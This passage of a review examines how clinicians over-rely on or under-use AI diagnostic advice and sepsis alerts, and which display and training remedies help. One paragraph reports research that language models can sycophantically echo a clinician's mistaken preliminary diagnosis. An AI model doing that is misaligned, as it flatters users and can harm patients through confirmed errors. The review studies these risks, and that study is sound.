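A randomised trial in Pakistan gives clearer evidence about doctors, because those who received good advice scored highly, leaving room for bad advice to lower scores. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers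 inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three doctors scored each participant's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the participant was in. Participating doctors who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis differed by 18.3 points. On that measure, a clinically reasonable alternative earned half marks, according to the trial's registration as reproduced on MedPath.

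These averages cover all six cases, so they understate how much wrong recommendations lowered scores. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points on the main score and 37 on the first-choice diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably even larger for doctors who read the wrong advice.

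However, the trial had no group without AI. Part of the difference between the groups may have come from good advice helping doctors who were stuck on a case, rather than from wrong advice misleading doctors in the other group. We therefore cannot tell from the trial how many patients the wrong advice would have harmed compared with no advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that because every participant had taken the course, the trial shows that training did not prevent the errors but cannot show whether it reduced them.

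Doctors may follow wrong advice from any confident adviser, human or AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

### Skill in the decision itself

Two breast imaging experiments compared doctors with different amounts of experience on the same task, which the skin study could only partly do. In the older one, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, radiologists assigned each mammogram to a standard category that reflects how likely cancer is. They believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI, but the researchers had written them, and 12 of the 40 were wrong. Ten earlier mammograms with correct suggestions had made the tool seem credible.

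The other is *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty trainee radiologists in Türkiye read 15 fictional written reports of breast scan findings. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of these estimates were deliberately wrong. The trainees chose a category and a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine scan in a year. All ten advanced trainees had completed a placement in breast imaging.

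| Task | Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorise a mammogram | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Choose the next step from a report | Early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of mammogram readers scored within three points of one another. When the suggestions were wrong, more experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced were right less than half the time. A usability test with only correct advice would have found almost no benefit from experience.

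The advanced trainees in Türkiye did much better. One reason may be that a written report states the suspicious findings outright, while a mammogram reader has to find them in the image. The study was also small. In its most worrying result, early-stage trainees chose the right next step for 92% of cancers when the estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong, but each percentage is based on 25 decisions.

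Early-stage trainees' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 out of 5 when it was right and 3 when it was wrong, compared with 5 and 1 among advanced trainees. The less experienced doctors seem to have suspected an error without being sure enough to overrule the estimate. Similarly, the nurses in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment trusted wrong recommendations less but still accepted half of them.

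All the participants in both studies were doctors, and those in the Turkish study were all training in the same specialty. Doctors with more practice at the particular decision were the best at resisting wrong advice. Similarly, the laypeople whom Xu and colleagues classed as deferential had been right less often without AI (65.8%) than the others (72.5%). Being able to do the task without the tool appears to protect people from wrong advice better than a general medical qualification does, but even long experience protects them only partly.

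The same trained non-specialist may judge some AI advice well and other advice poorly. A clinical officer who treats malaria every day may immediately spot a wrong recommendation about it, yet accept a wrong reading of a heart trace. Developers should therefore test users on each kind of decision that a tool advises on, and not assume that a result for one kind applies to the others.

Attitudes to AI may also matter. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that was right only half the time. Among people who believed the guidance came from an AI, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Among those who believed it came from humans, general trust in other people made no difference.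 But in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, general trust in AI had no clear relationship with trust in particular recommendations, so a developer could not safely use an attitude questionnaire to identify users at risk.

### When the tool misses something

Clinicians can also make omission errors, as Skitka's students did when their monitoring aid gave no prompt.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included more AI errors than usual. Even so, these professional readers missed cancers with the tool that they would have found without it.

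The risk is larger when a tool misses many cases. Independent researchers tested a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. If nurses take a low score as reassurance, they may delay checking on patients whose condition already worries them.

### People also leave good advice unused

People can also fail to benefit fully from a helpful aid, so the findings above don't show that they generally follow AI too much. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people had to detect a signal, with and without an automated aid. Some had an easier task than others, and some had a more reliable aid. The paper compares their results with what they could have achieved by making the best use of both their own judgement and the aid. Everyone fell short, and the shortfall was largest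 when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people had the most to gain from the aid.

The hypothetical health worker who settled disagreements with her tool by chance shows how this can happen. When the tool was right 80% of the time, she did five points worse than if she had always followed it, and when it was right 90% of the time, she did ten points worse. The shortfall would also grow to ten points if the tool stayed at 80% but a harder task lowered her own accuracy from 70% to 60%. In both cases it grows because she fails to rely on the tool more when she should, not because she trusts it less. The researchers explain their results the same way.

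The skin study shows signs of the same problem. After seeing advice from an AI that was right about 79% of the time, doctors put the correct diagnosis first in only about 33% of cases and included it among their three answers in about 60%. Many seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without believing it enough to put it first. That may have been reasonable for doctors who had only a photograph and no way to check the AI's record, but it left much correct advice unused.

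A randomised trial that Sánchez reviews found a similar gap with GPT-4, an early language model. Fifty doctors worked through complex written cases, and half of the doctors had access to the model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected good suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or asked the model poor questions. The trial did not test either explanation, so its results only suggest under-reliance.

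Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts, including doctors, are the most likely to override an algorithm, even when told that it is more accurate. This finding and the mammography results complicate the usual view of expertise. An expert who rejects more wrong advice may be better at spotting errors, or may just reject more advice in general. In the Turkish study, the advanced trainees did well with both right and wrong estimates, which suggests better judgement.

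### Planted errors and pretend patients

Many of these experiments included far more wrong advice than a good tool would give. The advice was wrong in 30% of the main mammography cases, and in half of the cases given to the doctors in Pakistan who received altered recommendations. Sánchez argues that the mammography study shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate how large the effect is in routine screening. The language models in these studies are also old, and current ones make fewer mistakes.

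A lower error rate means that fewer patients receive wrong advice, but users who rarely meet an error may also be less ready to catch one. But the people in *Leaving money on the table* relied on better aids less than they should have, which might leave them less exposed to the aids' errors. Without experiments that vary the error rate and count how often people accept wrong advice, it is uncertain whether a lower error rate makes users more or less likely to accept it.

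The skin study is the best available answer to the objection that error rates in these experiments are unrealistically high, because Xu and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy close to its real level. Wrong predictions still lowered laypeople's accuracy by 15 to 21 points, depending on the explanation. High error rates can also be realistic. About 88% of the hospital sepsis model's alerts were false alarms, and it missed most cases of sepsis.

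The lack of consequences is harder to deal with. No patient is harmed if a student makes a mistake in an exercise, so participants may save effort by copying the AI, whereas doctors who would have to answer for a missed cancer might look at the mammogram again. Comparing right and wrong advice within the same experiment does not remove this problem, because careless participants might copy both.

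But real work also lacks some of the conditions that make errors easy to catch. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. A nurse on a night shift may have much less, with several other patients to look after and alarms going off. Unlike the people in these experiments, though, she can examine the patient, repeat a measurement or ask a colleague. The doctors in Xu and colleagues' study could not see the patient and had no access to the patient's age or history.

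These differences could shift the results in either direction, so the percentages from the experiments do not reliably predict how many errors will get through in a particular clinic. Studies in working clinics, such as one with community health workers in Nigeria, can record decisions that affect real patients. But researchers cannot ethically plant dangerous advice in these studies, so they may need a very large number of cases to see enough of the tool's own serious mistakes.

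## Changes to display, sequence and training that reduce over-reliance

Some remedies for over-reliance make users think about the case before they accept the advice, and others try to make wrong advice easier to spot. Both kinds can also lead people to reject correct advice, and most take time. Many studies of these remedies emphasise overall accuracy, and much of the research was done online with members of the public who were paid a small fee for tasks outside their jobs.

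### Forcing users to stop and think

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people when they are making a decision so that they reason about the case instead of going with a quick impression. Doctors were already using checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose when *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. In the experiment, 199 online volunteers looked at photographs of meals and were asked to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some volunteers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

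When the AI was wrong, volunteers who faced one of these forcing steps chose its wrong ingredient in 48% of cases, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for the immediate group. Volunteers without AI found it in 49%, so the forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three steps worked about equally well.

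Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, these figures imply that accuracy on cases with correct advice fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise describes the forcing steps as reducing reliance on both correct and wrong advice.

Volunteers gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a developer who chose a design by user preference could easily pick the least safe one. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, they got the whole task right in 11% of cases with forcing and 2% without. Everyone else did so in 6% of cases with forcing and 3% without, a difference that could be chance.

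Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested gentler methods with people planning meals for diabetes. Questions from the AI that prompted users to reflect did not significantly improve their accuracy, and neither did asking them how confident they were. Each version had only 18 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

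*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and make people do worse. A nurse who has to give a reason for every decision may soon type "agree" each time, and then the step takes time without making her think.

### Asking for the user's own answer first

People who form a view before seeing the AI's advice can compare the two. The doctors in the skin-diagnosis study deferred to the AI more often when they saw its answer before giving their own, but a recent experiment found no benefit from answering first.

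*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Few specialised in cardiology, so most were close to trained non-specialists for this task. All participants listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise, while the other half saw the AI's answer first. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, but it correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

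In the last block, all the advice was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer matched the AI's. Participants who answered first were right in 52% of cases and accepted the wrong advice in the other 48%. Those who saw the AI's answer first were right in 65% and accepted the wrong advice in 35%. Before seeing the advice, those who answered first classified the recordings about as accurately as they had earlier, but with less confidence. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the AI, perhaps because of the 96% figure. Only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

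The last block was an unusual test because the researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture in each recording. With 24 people per group, the 13-point gap is imprecise. Still, the experiment shows that people who form a view beforehand do not always keep it when they are right.

Having doctors work out their own answer first can bias a chatbot's second opinion if they share that answer with it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, doctors in one group did this, pasting their answers into the chatbot along with the case. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's mistaken preliminary diagnosis may lead a model to make the same mistake, and that the clinician may then take the model's agreement as confirmation. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that recording both judgements independently before sharing either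 might reduce this risk.

### Showing how sure the tool is

A confidence display is meant to show users which advice to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the trial in Pakistan with altered ChatGPT recommendations, tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The researchers produced these case ratings by averaging the output of three language models from different families.

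Doctors who had this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points in those cases. But some of it may have come from green lights encouraging doctors to follow correct advice. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so their separate effects are unknown. The display might do worse on ChatGPT's own mistakes, because other language models may easily spot errors planted by a researcher but make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

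People respond to a confidence figure even when it is uninformative, so displaying one is useful only if it reflects how likely the AI is to be right. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online volunteers whether to accept an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Volunteers accepted 63% of verdicts with a displayed certainty above 50% and 47% of the others, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that both kinds were wrong equally often.

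Even a fairly good rating can lead to mistakes. Suppose a tool is wrong about 10 of 100 patients and shows a red light for 20 patients, including seven of those ten. A nurse who checks only the red lights may have time for all 20. But the tool is right about 13 of them, and she may reject some of those correct recommendations. The three wrong recommendations with a green light are probably more dangerous than they would be with no light.

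In Chen and colleagues' diabetes experiment, participants became more accurate when they saw confidence levels. But they had already answered each question twice, once alone and once with plain advice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about it for longer.

### Why explanations often fail

An explanation lets users check a tool's reasoning only if they already know enough to recognise bad reasoning. Suppose a phone app explains that a child probably has measles because the rash began on the face and spread downwards. A community health worker can ask the mother whether the rash spread that way. If it did, the explanation will seem sound, but the health worker may not know which other illnesses cause a similar rash. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output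 more often, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

Fluent text can also persuade people without giving them anything to check. *Who Does What* cites an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured wording increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

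Having the tool explain its doubts doesn't necessarily help either. Warren and colleagues' volunteers accepted wrong verdicts in 39% of cases if they read an explanation of the AI's verdict, 32% if they read an explanation of why the AI was or wasn't certain, and 36% if they read neither. These differences could be chance. Explanations did make people check less. Of the volunteers without one, 83% opened all the source documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

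Specialists seem to benefit more, though perhaps not because they catch more errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues, however, conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

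The figures for wrong advice do not support this well. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses in 30% of cases when they saw the reasoning, and in 25% to 31% when they saw little or none. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% versus 75%), so those radiologists had better advice to follow. When the researchers compared only cases in which every format was equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

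A third format listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. Radiologists who saw it still chose the AI's first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. The AI gave only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format, and not always on the same cases, so comparisons between the formats are rough.

### When an explanation makes an error cheap to check

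Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats reliance as a trade-off in which people check advice when the benefit seems worth the effort. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Unlike forcing steps, which make people put in effort, a good explanation reduces the effort they need.

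If a tool recommends 315 mg of paracetamol for a child, a community health worker may not know whether that is too much. But if the screen shows "21 kg × 15 mg per kg = 315 mg" and she has just weighed the child at 12 kg, she can see, without knowing any pharmacology, that someone swapped the digits of the weight and that the dose should be 180 mg.

An explanation that shows which facts about the patient the tool used suits trained non-specialists, because they often have better information about those facts than the tool does. It would not help if the tool had the right weight but used the wrong dose per kilogram. A list of what the tool did not consider, such as a stiff neck, could be just as easy to check.

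### Showing the underlying evidence

Many AI tools now cite guidelines or articles so that users can check the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians, who answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

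The table shows what happened when the physician's first answer and the AI's answer differed and one of them was right.

| | Physician thought a source supported the AI | Physician thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Own right answers kept | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer gave up their own right answer about two times in three. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, and the experiment had no group that saw the answer without sources, so this does not prove that the sources misled them. Paying attention to sources was still generally sensible. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported the AI's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise.

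The physicians were told to judge every source, which few people would do at work. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which people clicked on at least one of a chatbot's links only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, volunteers could open each claim's two documents on the same screen, and 64% opened both for every claim. Developers should therefore display the relevant passage beside the advice, but users still have to judge whether it applies. Some volunteers took statistics as a sign of a good source, although the researchers had hidden where the documents came from.

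### Giving evidence for and against the user's own hypothesis

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argued in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that even cognitive forcing keeps the focus on the machine's decision, because the tool still explains only its own answer. Miller proposed that tools should instead show the most likely options without recommending one. The user would choose which to explore and see the evidence for and against each. A clinical officer who suspects pneumonia might see that fast breathing and fever support it and that a wheeze counts against it, then check the evidence for and against asthma.

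In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), Le and colleagues asked 302 online volunteers to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The AI model was wrong on half of the houses. In those cases, volunteers who saw the model's recommendation agreed with it 74% of the time, compared with 53% for those who saw evidence for and against each price. But when the model was right, disagreement with it was also higher in the evidence group, at 24% compared with 18%. The two groups took about the same time. For one house, the evidence led every volunteer who saw it to the same wrong answer.

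Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. If people behaved the same way with a tool that was wrong 5% of the time, removing the recommendation would stop them from accepting wrong advice in about one of every 100 decisions, but would cause new errors in about six where the tool was right. The two effects would balance if the tool were wrong about 24% of the time. At a lower error rate, a hospital might still accept the trade if the errors it prevented were much more serious than the ones it caused.

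Other tests found no gain in accuracy. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 online volunteers estimated whether people earned more than the median income. Those who could open evidence for and against did no better than those given a plain recommendation or no AI. They also took longer to judge each person, at 52 seconds versus 41 in the other two groups. Only 63% of them opened both sides of the evidence every time.

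In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Miller and Michaela Benk asked 290 online volunteers to find hidden themes in sets of words. Volunteers given recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than those without AI. Volunteers who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same standard as those without AI. Accuracy was similar in all groups, but exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation. Volunteers who knew more about the task were better at it, but recommendations lowered their standard of evidence just as much.

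Trained non-specialists may find this approach especially hard because they have to weigh the evidence themselves. *Can Less Be More* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills) tested it on broken forearms in children, which health workers without specialist training often have to treat. When the system was wrong, the 10 medical students seemed to do worse if they had to test their own hypotheses than if they received a recommendation, while the 11 physicians did not. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance.

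A simpler option is for the AI to summarise the patient's data without recommending anything. Participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, had fewer concerns about summaries than about recommendations. One surgical trainee said of recommendations, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says." But a summary can omit something important, and users who regard it as objective may not look for what is missing.

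### Training that includes the tool's errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* showed that general training about AI is not enough to prevent over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than courses about errors in thinking.

More specific training uses examples of a particular tool's mistakes. A health worker might practise on cases where the malaria tool missed a stiff neck, and learn to check for one whenever the tool recommends a test. De Vries and colleagues cite a study of AI-assisted hiring that gives this approach some indirect support. In that study, people who knew the system could make errors checked its output more thoroughly and showed less automation bias. Novices benefited particularly from detailed instructions.

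Encountering AI errors is not enough to reduce over-reliance if users do not recognise them, as the heartbeat experiment shows. Telling users about each error may not be enough either. The nurses in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment did badly despite such feedback, although nobody taught them what the errors had in common.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a possible format for such training. In a pilot, second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. To test whether examples of errors help, researchers could train two groups of nurses for the same length of time and show only one group the tool's real mistakes. Both groups would then judge correct advice, errors like those shown, and new kinds of error. If the group shown mistakes rejected more correct advice as well as more errors,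 the examples might only have made them more suspicious.

### Comparing the remedies

A dagger (†) marks results from online volunteers.

| Remedy | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on under-reliance | Cost | Trained non-specialists tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | Lower in one test†, no benefit in another | Probably a small increase† | An extra answer per case | Nearly: doctors and students, few in cardiology |
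| Forced pause or request | From 64% to 48%†, but no effect on judgements of violence risk | Probably a small increase† | Up to 30 seconds per case, and users dislike it† | Not in the main experiment |
| Confidence display | Probably lower | Unclear | A reliable rating for every case | No, doctors with AI training |
| Explanation | Usually no lower†, but lower if checking is easy | No clear change† | Reading time, and less checking of sources† | No |
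| Underlying evidence | Higher if a source seems to support a wrong answer | Lower if a source seems to support a right one | Time to read and judge sources | No, dermatology physicians |
| Evidence for and against | From 74% to 53%†, but no gain in accuracy in two other tests† | From 18% to 24%† | Between no extra time and 20 seconds per decision† | Only ten medical students |
| Training with the tool's errors | Unknown | Unknown | Staff time, repeated when the tool changes | No |

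Developers can apply a remedy to only some cases. A 30-second wait for each of 60 patients would take half an hour of a clinic's day, but a wait for only the 12 least certain recommendations would take six minutes. Kornowicz describes an experiment in which Ma and colleagues selected cases in a similar way. Participants saw the AI's recommendation only when it was likely to be right, and otherwise saw just an explanation. This made them think more independently and reduced over-reliance. The approach depends on accurate estimates of when the tool is likely to be wrong, so a clinic would also need to count the errors among the recommendations shown without a wait.

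## Why users stop responding to alerts

A forced pause or a confidence display helps only users who still read the advice. Users may stop reading advice that arrives as alerts, such as sepsis warnings on a busy ward, partly because a tool that does well on stored records can still produce alerts that are mostly wrong.

### Why most alerts about a rare condition are wrong

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 patients (2%) are developing sepsis. A tool that catches only 80% of them and mistakenly flags 10% of the other 980 patients would raise 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. Only 14% of its 114 alerts would be correct, a share known as the tool's positive predictive value.

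Catching all 20 sepsis cases would barely increase the share of alerts that are correct, since 20 correct alerts out of 118 is only 17%. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 49 to 1, so the share depends mostly on how often the tool flags patients who don't have sepsis. If it caught 16 of the 20 cases but flagged 2% of patients without sepsis instead of 10%, it would raise about 36 alerts, and 45% of them would be correct.

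A better algorithm might achieve this without missing more patients. A hospital can also cut wrong alerts by raising the score that triggers one, but some patients with sepsis will then score too low to trigger an alert. The last column of the table assumes that the catch rate drops to 60%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Original tool | Better algorithm | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alerts | 16 | 16 | 12 |
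| Wrong alerts | 98 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 45% | 38% |
| Patients with sepsis missed | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The stricter threshold spares staff 78 wrong alerts but misses four more patients. It could still help more patients if staff act on a larger share of its alerts. Nurses who act on half of the original tool's alerts, right or wrong, reach eight patients with sepsis. If they act on 80% of the stricter tool's alerts, they reach nine or ten. The stricter threshold helps more patients whenever it raises the response rate by more than a third, because the original tool gives a third more right alerts (16 versus 12). Developers cannot learn from stored records how staff will respond at each threshold, so they have to measure it.

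Real sepsis tools have similar figures. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of tools for emergency care, found that most caught 80% to 90% of cases, but that often only 15% to 20% of alerts were correct.

### One patient can set off many alerts

Even 15% may be too optimistic, because it counts each patient once, while a nurse may see several alerts about the same patient. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used electronic health record system. They ran it silently on 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. When they counted each visit once, 14.5% of the flagged visits involved sepsis, or about one for every six that did not.

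But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers checked hour by hour, sepsis followed a high score within eight hours only 4% of the time, or 24 wrong alerts for every right one. A nurse would probably see a rate between the two figures, depending on how often the hospital repeats alerts about a patient the tool has already flagged.

Many hospitals let staff temporarily mute repeat alerts. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert from a sepsis prediction model, and the model became worse at separating patients who were about to develop sepsis from those who were not. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The researchers think early false alarms triggered mutes that blocked later, well-timed alerts. They did not adjust the model to local patients, and doing so might have improved it. Nobody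 saw the alerts, so the study does not show how staff would have responded.

### Responding to alerts and relying on silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two ways of responding to a warning system. Compliance is acting when an alert appears. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, is taking no precautions as long as no alert appears. A nurse complies when she checks a patient because of a sepsis alert, and she relies on the system when she skips a check because there has been no alert.

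In theory, the two should depend on different kinds of error. Wrong alerts give users less reason to respond to the next one, and missed cases make the absence of an alert less reassuring. In the example above, the original tool gives no alert for 886 patients, of whom 882 (99.5%) do not have sepsis. That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because 98% of all the patients did not have sepsis.

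People adjust imperfectly to how reliable a warning has been. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looking for a visual signal partly matched their responses to how informative the warnings were, but they kept responding to uninformative ones throughout the experiment.

Wrong alerts can also make users less willing to rely on a system when it indicates that there is no problem. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler had 60 students search blurred grids of numbers for the digit 3. Before each grid, a red cue warned that the digit was there or a green cue indicated that it was not. The accuracy of the green cues did not affect how readily students followed the red ones. But when only 75% of red cues were right, students ignored the green cues as well, even though 90% of those were right. When 95% of red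 cues were right, students used the green ones.

Each comparison involved only about 30 students, and half of the grids contained the digit, whereas a nurse may see sepsis in one patient in 50. Still, ward alerts that are right 14% of the time are much less reliable than the red cues that put these students off. Users might ignore such alerts and also draw no reassurance when the tool gives none. That lack of reassurance would at least protect them from the kind of omission error that the British breast-screening readers made when the AI failed to prompt them.

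Testers can measure both responses if they include cases without the tool. Wiczorek and colleagues calculated each student's response bias, *c*, with and without cues:

- Response to alerts: *c* without cues − *c* after an alert
- Reliance on silence: *c* after silence − *c* without cues

Zero means the cue made no difference, and higher values mean it had more influence. A hospital that compared only patients with and without alerts could not tell how much of the difference came from the tool, because nurses would probably have checked the sickest patients anyway.

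Some wrong alerts may harm trust and compliance less than others. In a driving simulator study, *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee compared random false alarms with alarms set off by situations the driver did not consider dangerous, and found that the two kinds affected trust and compliance differently. Similarly, a false sepsis alert may reduce trust in a tool less if the patient has a fever and turns out to have flu than if the patient is sitting up and eating lunch, though this needs testing on wards.

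### Repeated alerts, workload and time

Most of the detailed evidence on fatigue comes from older alerts that follow fixed rules, such as a warning that two drugs interact. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite earlier findings that clinicians override (dismiss or do not follow) 49% to 96% of alerts. They analysed three and a half years of records from 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners in New York primary care clinics. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

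The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

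These are associations, and clinicians with more reminders may also have had more complicated patients, although the analysis adjusted for the number of illnesses. If the associations are causal, a hospital would gain more from removing repeated alerts than from reducing the number of patients per clinician. Nurse practitioners were about four and a half times as likely as physicians to accept a drug warning, but still accepted only 0.9% of them. The records do not show whether the nurse practitioners were more careful or more deferential.

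*Public health communications and alert fatigue* found that each additional public health message per week cut the odds that health care providers could recall a message's content by 41%.

Acknowledging an alert takes little time. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a 2026 study of sinus infections, prescribers took a median of seven seconds. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* reports that doctors in a heart failure trial saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts on days when they received one from the trial. At seven seconds each, those 28 alerts would take just over three minutes a day.

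Checking the patient takes much longer. If a nurse needs ten minutes to rule out sepsis, the 98 wrong alerts in the example would take about 16 hours of nursing time. The 20 from the stricter tool would take about three hours. Interruptions also break concentration. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, an October 2026 study of a heart and chest intensive care unit, all 14 participants raised alarm fatigue when asked about introducing AI. One participant estimated that 85% of existing alarms were false, but felt ethically obliged to check every one.

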